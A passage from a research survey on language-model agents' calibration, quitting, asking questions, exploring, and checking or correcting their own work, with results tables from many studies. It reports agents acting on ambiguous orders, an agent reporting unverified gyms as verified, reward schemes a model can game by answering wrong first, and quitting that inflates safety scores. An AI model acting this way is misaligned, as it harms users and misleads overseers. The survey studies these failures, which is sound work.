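ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of runs in group b and n is the total. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), language-model agents halfway through long tasks gave an average confidence of 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of the runs succeeded. The calibration error was 46 points, almost exactly the difference between these two averages. That can only happen if confidence was too high in practically every group. Confidence at the last step was better calibrated but still much too high.

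Subtracting 46 points from the agent's confidence would correct the overconfidence only if it were always this large. That figure comes from tasks with known results, and nobody can check that it still holds in new conditions until results come in. Subtracting a fixed amount also doesn't help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. An agent that always reports 31 per cent confidence on these tasks is well calibrated on average but gives no warning about any particular run. Researchers measure how well confidence distinguishes runs with the AUROC, the probability that a random successful run has a higher confidence than a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. *Last Step Matters* found that confidence had little power to predict failure early in a task, when a warning could prevent the most damage.

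In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate. Although the agents had less information before starting, their estimates then tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished work. The difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

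Two newer methods learn to estimate confidence from the results of runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate estimator on the whole record of a run instead of only its final output, and reports that the estimator transfers to other tasks without retraining. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains the agent itself to predict at each step whether the run will succeed. Its reinforcement learning method already has the agent attempt each task several times, so the success labels require no extra runs. Both methods learn from tasks that someone could score. If a migration lost telephone numbers and nobody noticed, it would be labeled a success and would train the estimator to be confident.

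### Permission to quit

An agent that recognises a risk still has to act on it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested how an instruction to quit affects agents' safety and helpfulness. They ran 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests are mostly legitimate but leave out something important, and the simulator steers events towards risky situations. The language model Qwen3-32B both generated the tools' responses and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

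Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action, or lacked the information or knowledge to act safely. It also told the agent not to quit if a safe action could supply the missing information. In one task, the user wanted all their Bitcoin sent to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. Under the first two sets of instructions, the agent sent everything to the first address, even when it had noticed the ambiguity. Under the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

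Across all the models, the full instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mere permission to quit raised safety by only 0.17. The results for five of the models show how much the effect varied:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
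| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 |

The average loss of helpfulness was small because helpfulness fell by about 0.10 for the six proprietary models but rose by about 0.04 for the six open-weight runs. Safety rose by 0.64 for the proprietary models and by about 0.15 for the open-weight runs, most of which rarely quit.

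The safety scores don't show that agents quit the right tasks. A run in which the agent does nothing risky scores 3, so quitting immediately earns close to a perfect score. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit 72 per cent of its tasks at random before doing anything, and scored as before on the others, its safety score would have been 2.45, higher than the 2.22 it achieved. Its helpfulness hardly fell, which is better evidence that it chose the right tasks to quit. If each abandoned task scored zero for helpfulness, quitting at random would have reduced its helpfulness score to 0.29.

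But the helpfulness score may be too high for agents that quit. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that can't finish should explain why and be as helpful as possible. Benjamin Plaut, who supervised the quitting study, later found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness-scoring instructions overlapped heavily with safety. The tasks were also chosen to be risky, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would abandon an ordinary task for no reason.

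Stopping can also be unsafe. In one ToolEmu task, the agent has to send a fire engine to a burning building, so stopping could delay help. In the retailer example, an agent that quits after moving half the customers could leave new orders going to the wrong database.

Another weakness is that Qwen3-32B, the judge, was also one of the tested agents, and scored only 0.49 for safety. A person might disagree with many of its judgements, and errors in the simulated tools could also affect the scores. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, ran ToolEmu with a different simulator but the same family of judge and the original safety instructions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.39 for safety in that study without any instruction to quit, compared with 0.45 in the quitting study. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than the absolute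 scores.

### Whether cautious training lasts

The Llama models mostly didn't follow the instructions, so Plaut tried training instead. He had expected the models to start out safe and become less so when he trained them for helpfulness, as earlier work had found with chatbots. But the open-weight models he tested scored poorly on safety from the start, because they typically acted at the first opportunity. When asked to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug, one model guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day and entered it in the record.

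So he first trained four models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, for safety and then for helpfulness. The method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of recorded runs on the same task and makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one. Two language models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, acted as judges and scored the runs. Each trained model was then tested on new tasks and scored by the judge whose scores hadn't been used to train it. This reduces the chance that a model merely learned one judge's quirks, but both judges could miss the same problems.

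Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived with

persistence = [Safety(S then H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)],

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. If helpfulness training alone gives a safety score of 1.5 and safety training alone gives 2.5, a persistence of 0.84 means that the model with both stages scores 2.34. The average was 0.84. After safety training, the model in the drug example asked for the new dose.

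When helpfulness training came first, almost none of its effect remained after safety training. Average persistence was 0.11 or 0.04, depending on the training settings. Both orders therefore left the models much closer to models given only safety training than to those given only helpfulness training. This may mean that safe habits are durable, or only that the helpfulness training was weak. Plaut doubts the second explanation but has not ruled it out.

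Across all the training runs, models that became safer tended to become less helpful (R² = 0.77 for a linear fit). Even training on both scores at once did not remove the trade-off, although the data contained runs that did well on both. In those runs, the agents typically looked up missing facts before acting or offered the user clear options. The study covers one benchmark, one training method and four models far from the current frontier, so it provides little evidence on whether the safety training of today's commercial agents would last.

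### Asking the user

Asking a question can be less disruptive than abandoning the task, but agents differ greatly in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each through 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first came on average 43 per cent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a migration, the agent could already have run a destructive command by then.

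An agent can also learn to ask questions when it doesn't need to. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment with Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind, which had learned to ask for the values of unknown quantities in a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a redundant question. This is another example of goal misgeneralisation, because the model had learned to ask at least one question rather than to ask when it needed information.

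*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which missing information affects success across 700 incompletely described software tasks. It found that users can best answer questions that are pitched at a suitable technical level and concern behaviour they can observe, rather than the program's internal state. For example, the retailer's manager can say whether customers must be able to log in tonight, but probably not whether the copying tool deletes rows.

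*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the exchange moves the model's belief towards what the user wants. In the Bitcoin task, the answer could raise the probability of the right address from 0.5 to nearly 1, whereas a question about how to format the receipt would leave it unchanged. Scoring a question this way requires knowing the user's true goal, which is possible in training but not in use. The score also ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do. A question that raises the probability from 0.98 to 1 scores very little, but it may be the most important one to ask if the remaining 2 per cent is the chance of losing a database. The theorems on asking for help avoid this problem by using survival as the standard.

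### Exploring before the task

Some gaps the agent can fill by itself. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, let language-model agents explore three text-based simulated worlds before giving them a task: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. For each world, a program lists checkpoints, such as rooms, objects and actions that work on them. The measure of exploration is

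coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints.

The program checks each one by matching text in the world's responses, so no language model has to judge the result.

Given up to 100 steps and no task, Claude Opus 4.5 found 90 per cent of the checkpoints on average, GPT-4.1 49 per cent and the small open model Qwen3-4B 29 per cent. Training Qwen3-4B only to complete tasks reduced its coverage to 19 per cent. One agent trained this way looked at a bedroom once and declared its exploration finished.

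Ye and colleagues then gave each explorer's notes to the same untrained Qwen3-4B and measured how often it completed its tasks. Claude's notes raised the success rate by 8.6 percentage points, but Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2. Shallow exploration seems to be worse than none, presumably because incomplete notes mislead the agent.

Rewarding coverage in some of the training runs raised success rates. A Qwen3-4B trained only on tasks succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time, and 73.5 per cent when it explored first. With one exploration run for every five task runs in training, it succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time without exploring first and 79.5 per cent when it did. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the training itself. In failed runs, agents with this training repeated the same action 25 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without it. They also coped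 better with distributional shift, which the researchers tested directly by moving objects, changing what actions required or adding distracting items.

None of these scores includes a penalty for damage. The agent's instructions tell it to execute an action to find out what it does, even if the result seems obvious, and to note which actions are reversible. In a simulated kitchen, it can learn that slicing an apple is irreversible without damaging anything real. On the retailer's live database, an agent following the same instructions would run the undocumented copying tool. Even only reading data can do harm, for example if a slow search of two million records blocks customers' orders.

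Ye and colleagues acknowledge that agents which are better at discovering tools and rules could interact with their surroundings in unexpected ways. They recommend permission controls, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions, but their experiments don't test any of these. They also note that real environments are often too large to explore fully in advance, so an agent would have to choose what to investigate during the task. It would then be experimenting on the live system, and the harm a bad experiment could do would depend on what the engineers allow the agent to access.

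## Experiments with language models that check their own answers

In what researchers call intrinsic self-correction, a language model reviews its own answer without help from a tool, a person or an answer key. Unlike an agent that explores its surroundings before a task, the model gathers no new facts and can only reapply what it already knows. Developers often ask for this review anyway, because it takes one extra instruction and some computing time. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it improves answers or only changes them.

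### The first claims

Much of the early optimism came from Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. One model writes an answer, comments on it and uses the comments to rewrite it, repeating this for several rounds. The researchers reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over a single answer, although on school mathematics the method helped only when the model also received feedback based on the correct answers.

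Other groups had reported gains on reasoning questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the sharpening theory, traced some of these gains to the stopping rule. After each round, the experimenters compared the model's answer with the correct one and stopped once they matched, so the model could fix a wrong answer but had no chance to change a right one.

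Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model and test | First answer | Stops when correct | Model decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
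| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, multi-step factual questions | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The common-sense questions have five options each, so guessing can account for most of GPT-3.5's gain with help. The model got 24.2 per cent of the questions wrong at first. Two different guesses among the four remaining options would include the right one half the time, which would raise the score to 87.9 per cent without any reasoning.

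Some of the losses are less certain than they look. GPT-4 answered only 200 mathematics questions and 200 common-sense questions, so its drop from 82 to 80 per cent is a difference of four answers. The wording of the review request also mattered. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 was asked to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. But even with a neutral request that allowed for the answer being correct or incorrect, Llama-2 fell from 64.0 to 36.5 per cent on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was right.

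They also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. One compared a debate method that used nine answers per question with a single answer. In the debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another for two rounds and scored 83.0 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 76.7 per cent for the single answer. A majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2 per cent.

The other concerned the instructions. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback, not the initial request, made clear that every concept had to appear. In a rerun, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When the initial request included the requirement, the first answer covered 81.8 per cent, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1 per cent.

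### GPT-4 against a checker that is never wrong

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, assessed the quality of the check separately from the quality of the answers. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems in each of four categories. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to find a sequence of moves to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the moves.

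In one arrangement, GPT-4 judged its own solution and tried again if it found fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, an ordinary program that could not make mistakes did the judging. In a third, GPT-4 received the original question again and again, with no record of its failures, until the program accepted an answer. These are the percentages solved:

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says right or wrong | Same question, up to 15 times |
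|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, right or wrong. It approved 25 of 382 wrong colourings and only 5 of 118 right ones. Its verdicts were 72 per cent accurate overall, but the odds that an approved colouring was right were only about 0.65 times the odds for an unchecked one.

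The last column suggests that most of the benefit came from having many attempts and a reliable way to pick a correct one. Stechly and colleagues argue that the content of the criticism hardly mattered, but their Blocksworld results include an exception. When the program named the first faulty move instead of only rejecting the plan, the success rate rose from 60 to 87 per cent, higher than GPT-4 achieved in 25 unguided attempts.

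Few real tasks have a program that never errs, and poor outside information can be worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent accurate search results, no results or misleading ones, keeping everything else the same. On multi-step factual questions, a small Qwen model scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. When only the early results were misleading, its score recovered to 39.1. For the retailer's agent, a monitoring page that wrongly shows last night's backup as complete could do more harm than no page at all.

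### Checking another model's work

In the experiments described so far, either the model checked its own answers or a program that makes no mistakes checked them. Lu and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which language models check one another's answers. They used nine benchmarks: three sets of generated problems (logic formulas, Sudoku and matrix multiplication), two sets of mathematics questions, and four sets that test common sense, social science or natural science. The checking model saw a question and an answer, reasoned about them and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

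The paper covers 37 models. Of these, 21 are post-trained models, which developers had trained further after the initial training on text, and 16 are base models, which had only that initial training. The paper's description of the set-up omits four of the base models, all from the Llama3 family, but they appear in the full list. Most of the results about checking concern the 21 post-trained models, which come from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

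Lu and colleagues compared models by verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers that a checker accepts. On average, gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when the checker was another model in the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

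Part of this pattern may come from averaging. Each checker's cross-family figure averages the results for all the solvers in other families, many of them weak. A solver that is right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right 40 per cent of the time can gain up to 60. A strong model therefore has little room to gain when it checks itself, but the small models it checks from other families often have much more. Giving one solver's answers to several checkers would be a cleaner test. Averaging is less likely to explain the difference in accepted errors, which does not depend directly on a solver's room to improve, though strong solvers' errors may also be more subtle.

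The family labels are approximate too. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that developers trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so a DeepSeek checker and a Qwen solver may have more in common than models from separate families would. If anything, this should reduce the measured advantage of cross-family checking.

Training for reasoning raised the average accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4 points, but they then accepted more of their own wrong answers. They also gained less from checking their own answers and more from checking those of other model families.

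Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a separate check to find. They searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

The explanation is plausible, but the search counts words rather than successful checks. A model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake. The phrases also appear in the two families with the most reasoning training, which differ from the others in other ways too. And the explanation accounts for small gains better than for why reasoning training made models accept more of their own errors. The errors that survive a model's first check may be the ones it cannot detect, or the training may make it more likely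 to approve familiar reasoning, and counting phrases cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why a model misses its own errors

One likely cause is that the false belief that produced an answer is still there when the model checks it, just as the retailer's agent might trust the copying tool both before and after running it. Lu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by converting models' solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring how close they were. Among 108 pairs of a solver and a checker from different families, checkers whose solutions were more similar to the solver's tended to accept more errors, and the gains from checking were smaller. A second measure of similarity, based on how predictable the solver's text was to the checker, showed the same pattern across families. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear relation.

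Models may also favour text because they wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own writing. This would differ from a blind spot about leading zeros, which would make a model miss the lost digits in anyone's migration. A model that favours its own text would judge its own migration more leniently than an equally bad one by another model. Lu and colleagues' similarity scores cannot separate the two faults, because a solution that resembles the checker's own may share both the checker's mistakes and its style.

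Rewriting an answer in another style before checking it might reduce a preference for familiar text, but it would not fix a blind spot. That requires a checker with different knowledge or a source of facts outside the model.

Models also have difficulty finding their mistakes. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) identifies this as the main obstacle, because models could often repair an argument when the researchers told them where it went wrong. Giving a model its own guess at the location can make it correct fewer errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 per cent of its wrong answers without a hint and 15.5 per cent when given its own guess about where the error was. For a Claude model, the rate fell from 29.1 to 12.8 per cent.

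That Claude model detected only 10.1 per cent of its errors but corrected more than that. It presumably corrected the undetected ones by solving those problems again and doing better by luck or with a different approach. Repeated rounds raised its correction rate to 60.8 per cent, but this rate covers only answers that began wrong, so it doesn't count any right answers that the extra rounds made wrong.

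*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) presents a method intended to limit that kind of damage. The method keeps the validated part of a solution and regenerates the rest, whereas Self-Refine starts again from the beginning. If the model validates a faulty step, every later attempt will contain it.

### Training a model to correct itself

Huang, Stechly and Lu, each with colleagues, tested models without training them specifically for the experiments. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues (the SCoRe method) and by Ma and colleagues as showing that reinforcement learning can train models to verify and correct their own answers.

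The choice of reward matters here. Let r₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let r₂ score the second answer in the same way. If training rewards only r₂, a model that puts all its effort into the first answer and then repeats it earns as much as one that has learned to correct mistakes. A trainer could add a bonus for improvement:

reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

With α = 0.5, the model gets a reward of 1.5 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for giving the right answer twice, and −0.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It can therefore get the highest reward by answering wrongly first and then correcting the answer, even when it could have been right the first time. To prevent this, the trainer also has to keep the first answer from getting worse, for instance by adding a penalty when it drifts away from the original model's answer. Even then, the model learns to correct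 only the kinds of mistakes it makes on the training questions.

Other developers train a checker, either separately or together with the solver, as Sareen and colleagues did in 2025. Training both together lets the checker practise on the solver's current mistakes rather than earlier ones. Lu and colleagues used only untrained checkers, so their results don't rule out good self-checking after such training.

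These methods all need a reliable source of correct answers. In school mathematics, a program can compare the final number with an answer key. Proofs written in ordinary language have no answer key, so mathematicians or another model must judge them. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof-checking program can judge it, and the result can be used to train both the solver and the learned checker. If the solver's reward depends only on the learned checker's approval, training will favour proofs whose faults the checker misses, much as the Road Runner agent found the corner that the Blocker did not guard. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) argues that the need for strong outside supervision and costly training limits how far these methods can scale.

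### How far newer models have overtaken the 2023 result

Two studies from 2026 show that "cannot self-correct" is now too strong as a general statement, and also why an average gain can mislead. Zhang examined 29 models whose weights are public and recorded what happened to each answer. If a is the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

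Δ = (1 − a)R − aH.

Revision helps only while the model's initial accuracy, a, is below R/(R + H). On a reading test with yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers (R) and spoiled 5.4 per cent of its right ones (H), which puts the break-even point at 87 per cent. The model started at 89 per cent, so revision made it slightly less accurate even though R was much larger than H. If the retailer's agent had the same rates and wrote 1,000 migration plans, 900 of them sound, revision would repair 35 plans and spoil about 49.

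Across the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading test, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The largest gains call for some caution. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent in mathematics, but the older Llama-2 had started at 62.0 per cent on the same test in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Llama-3.1-8B's low starting score may reflect how the experiment requested or read the first answers, in which case the second pass mostly made up for a poor start. Zhang also acknowledges using different procedures for different models, which makes some comparisons harder to interpret. One reasoning model ran out of space before completing its reasoning in nearly half of its first attempts.

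The wording of a request to revise still matters as much as it did in 2023. When Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers with five different instructions to revise, every instruction lowered average accuracy on the reading test, though neutral wording lowered it the least. Forceful suggestions to change the answer led models to replace more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse.

A program could instead select which answers to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading test, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, but selective revision raised it to 86.0. In another case, the program blocked every useful change, losing a gain of 27.6 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because, for some cases, the records do not show that the program was tested on questions it had not been trained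 on.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer commercial models and found the clearest break with the older results. One of their tasks was satisfiability, or SAT, in which the model must make each variable in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula is true. A solution can be hard to find, but checking one only takes substituting the values. The table compares this with difficult multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning:

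| Model | SAT, before and after | Expert questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On SAT, revision replaced a right answer with a wrong one on at most 2.1 per cent of the formulas, which suggests that the models were checking their answers. On the expert questions, revision looked more like answering afresh than finding mistakes. DeepSeek V3.1 abandoned 63 per cent of its right first answers, and its score rose only because it replaced even more wrong answers with right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77 per cent of its right first answers.

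The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, all five models improved significantly when they had to write out an answer, but only two did when they chose from a list. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns and scored worse. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy the answers to each type of puzzle were to verify, and self-correction tended to help more on the types rated easier.

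The 2023 result therefore no longer holds for problems with explicit conditions that a model can test one by one. It holds up better for knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where gains are small, uneven or absent. One of Huang and colleagues' complaints also applies to the new evidence, because Stav and colleagues compared two or three calls to a model with a single call and did not test whether a majority vote over the same number of answers would have done equally well.

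A second check is therefore more useful to the retailer's agent when the engineer has written down the conditions, such as keeping the leading zeros in every telephone number, because the agent can compare its plan with each one. The agent still can't find out whether last night's backup exists by rereading its plan.

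## Experiments with agents that test their own work

A model that rereads its answer can only apply what it already knows. An agent that can run commands can also compile its program, query the database or open the file it has just written. The output comes from outside the model, so the agent can discover that a belief was false. But the agent still chooses what to test and interprets the output. For example, an agent copying a retailer's customer records to a new database could count the rows in both databases correctly and still miss that the telephone numbers have lost their leading zeros.

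The final score of a run is a poor measure of how good the agent's checks were. A correct result may have been right from the start, or the agent may have found and fixed an error. To tell which happened, researchers need to know whether the work was correct when the agent checked it.

### Replaying a run to its first complete solution

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure this. They ran ten language models as agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each model tried every task three times. The software that connected the models to the computer included no instruction to check their work.

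Three language models, one of which was also among the ten agents, then read the record of each run. They identified the earliest command after which the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted, whether the agent then checked that solution, and what the first round of checks showed. In a fresh copy of the task, Luo and colleagues repeated the agent's commands up to the point where the solution was complete and ran the benchmark's official grading program on the result. This let them compare the official grade with the outcome of the agent's own check.

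In one run, the agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. It ran the proof checker on its first full version, and the checker rejected a step on line 13. The agent corrected the step and ran the checker again. The second version passed both the checker and the official grading.

On average, the ten agents checked 99.53 per cent of their complete solutions. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65 per cent of the time. But the checks found only 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36 per cent of the errors found. Of the solutions that passed the checks, 51.52 per cent were correct.

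That last figure is low partly because only 32 per cent of first solutions were right. The checks passed about 90 per cent of right solutions but also just under 40 per cent of wrong ones, so a pass raised the chance that a solution was right only from 32 to about 52 per cent.

The results for six of the agents, in per cent, show how much they varied:

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Passed solutions that were right | Final solution right |
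|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 66.0 | 32.7 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 | 78.7 |

The stronger agents exposed a smaller share of their own errors than the weakest one, but repaired far more of those they exposed. This result fits Song and colleagues' suggestion that an accurate model's remaining errors are harder to spot, but it doesn't show that stronger models are worse at checking, because each agent checked a different set of mistakes.

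The labelling rules also affect what these figures mean. A check counted as a pass if it produced the expected result, even if it only confirmed that a file existed. An error counted as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent didn't notice it at first. Only the first round of checks counted. The percentages therefore describe the evidence from those checks and don't measure how far to trust an agent's final report.

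Many agents kept working after a first pass. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 points between its first and final solutions, but fixing errors exposed in the first round accounts for only about 19 of those points. Most of the other 10 must come from fixing wrong solutions that initially passed.

Using three language models to do the labelling adds some uncertainty. The models decided where each replay should stop, without seeing the official grades. All three chose exactly the same point in 74 per cent of runs, and a majority vote settled most of the rest. People reviewed the labels for only 20 runs, and the models scored between 77 and 87 per cent against those reviewed labels.

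### Evidence that agents see and do not use

An agent can receive evidence of an error and still fail to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which groups of agents answered questions or wrote programs. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended. The agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence reached an agent but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

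Agents responded to a sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the same false belief, so the problem returned in another form. The retailer's agent would do this if it saw rows disappearing, blamed a slow connection and ran the copying tool again.

These figures come only from failed runs. They leave out every run in which an agent noticed a contradiction and recovered, so they can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. A language model labelled all the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well its labels agree with a person's.

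### Learning to rescue one's own attempts

Developers often train a weaker "student" model to imitate complete, successful runs by a stronger "teacher" model. In those runs the teacher checks and repairs its own solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's. Luo and colleagues therefore had the student work until it produced its first complete solution. The teacher then took over in the same environment, with an instruction to check the solution, repair any fault and check again.

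They kept only the runs that passed official grading, deleted the instruction and trained the student on what remained. The training minimised

loss = −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over steps t after the handover,

where aₜ is the teacher's action at step t, hₜ is everything that happened before it and π is the student's policy. The loss falls as the student gives more probability to the teacher's actions. Because the sum starts at the handover, the student sees its own faulty attempt but is not trained to repeat it.

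Luo and colleagues trained three models on about 7,500 examples each. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models on the teacher's complete runs, using the same tasks and the same number of examples. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, tested whether the training carried over to a different kind of work. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Model and test | Before training | Teacher's complete runs | Teacher takes over |
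|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, TerminalBench | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

The takeover method did better in all six comparisons. Imitating complete runs lowered performance on SWE-bench, most of all for the smallest model, while the takeover method mostly avoided this drop.

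Better checking explains only part of the improvement. On average, the students' first solutions became 5.5 points more accurate, and the gain from first to final solution grew by 7.2 points. More than two-fifths of the improvement therefore came from better first solutions, before the students checked anything. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to verify may also affect earlier decisions, but they leave the question open.

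To test how much the student's own mistakes matter, the researchers varied which model wrote the first part of each run. The teacher always wrote the rest. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 33.3 per cent of tasks after training on continuations of its own attempts and 29.2 per cent after training on continuations of the teacher's. Training on continuations of two other models' attempts gave results in between, which varied a lot from run to run.

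Like other ways of training a model to correct itself, the method depends on a reliable grader, which here is the official program that filters the examples.

### When the tool returns a wrong answer

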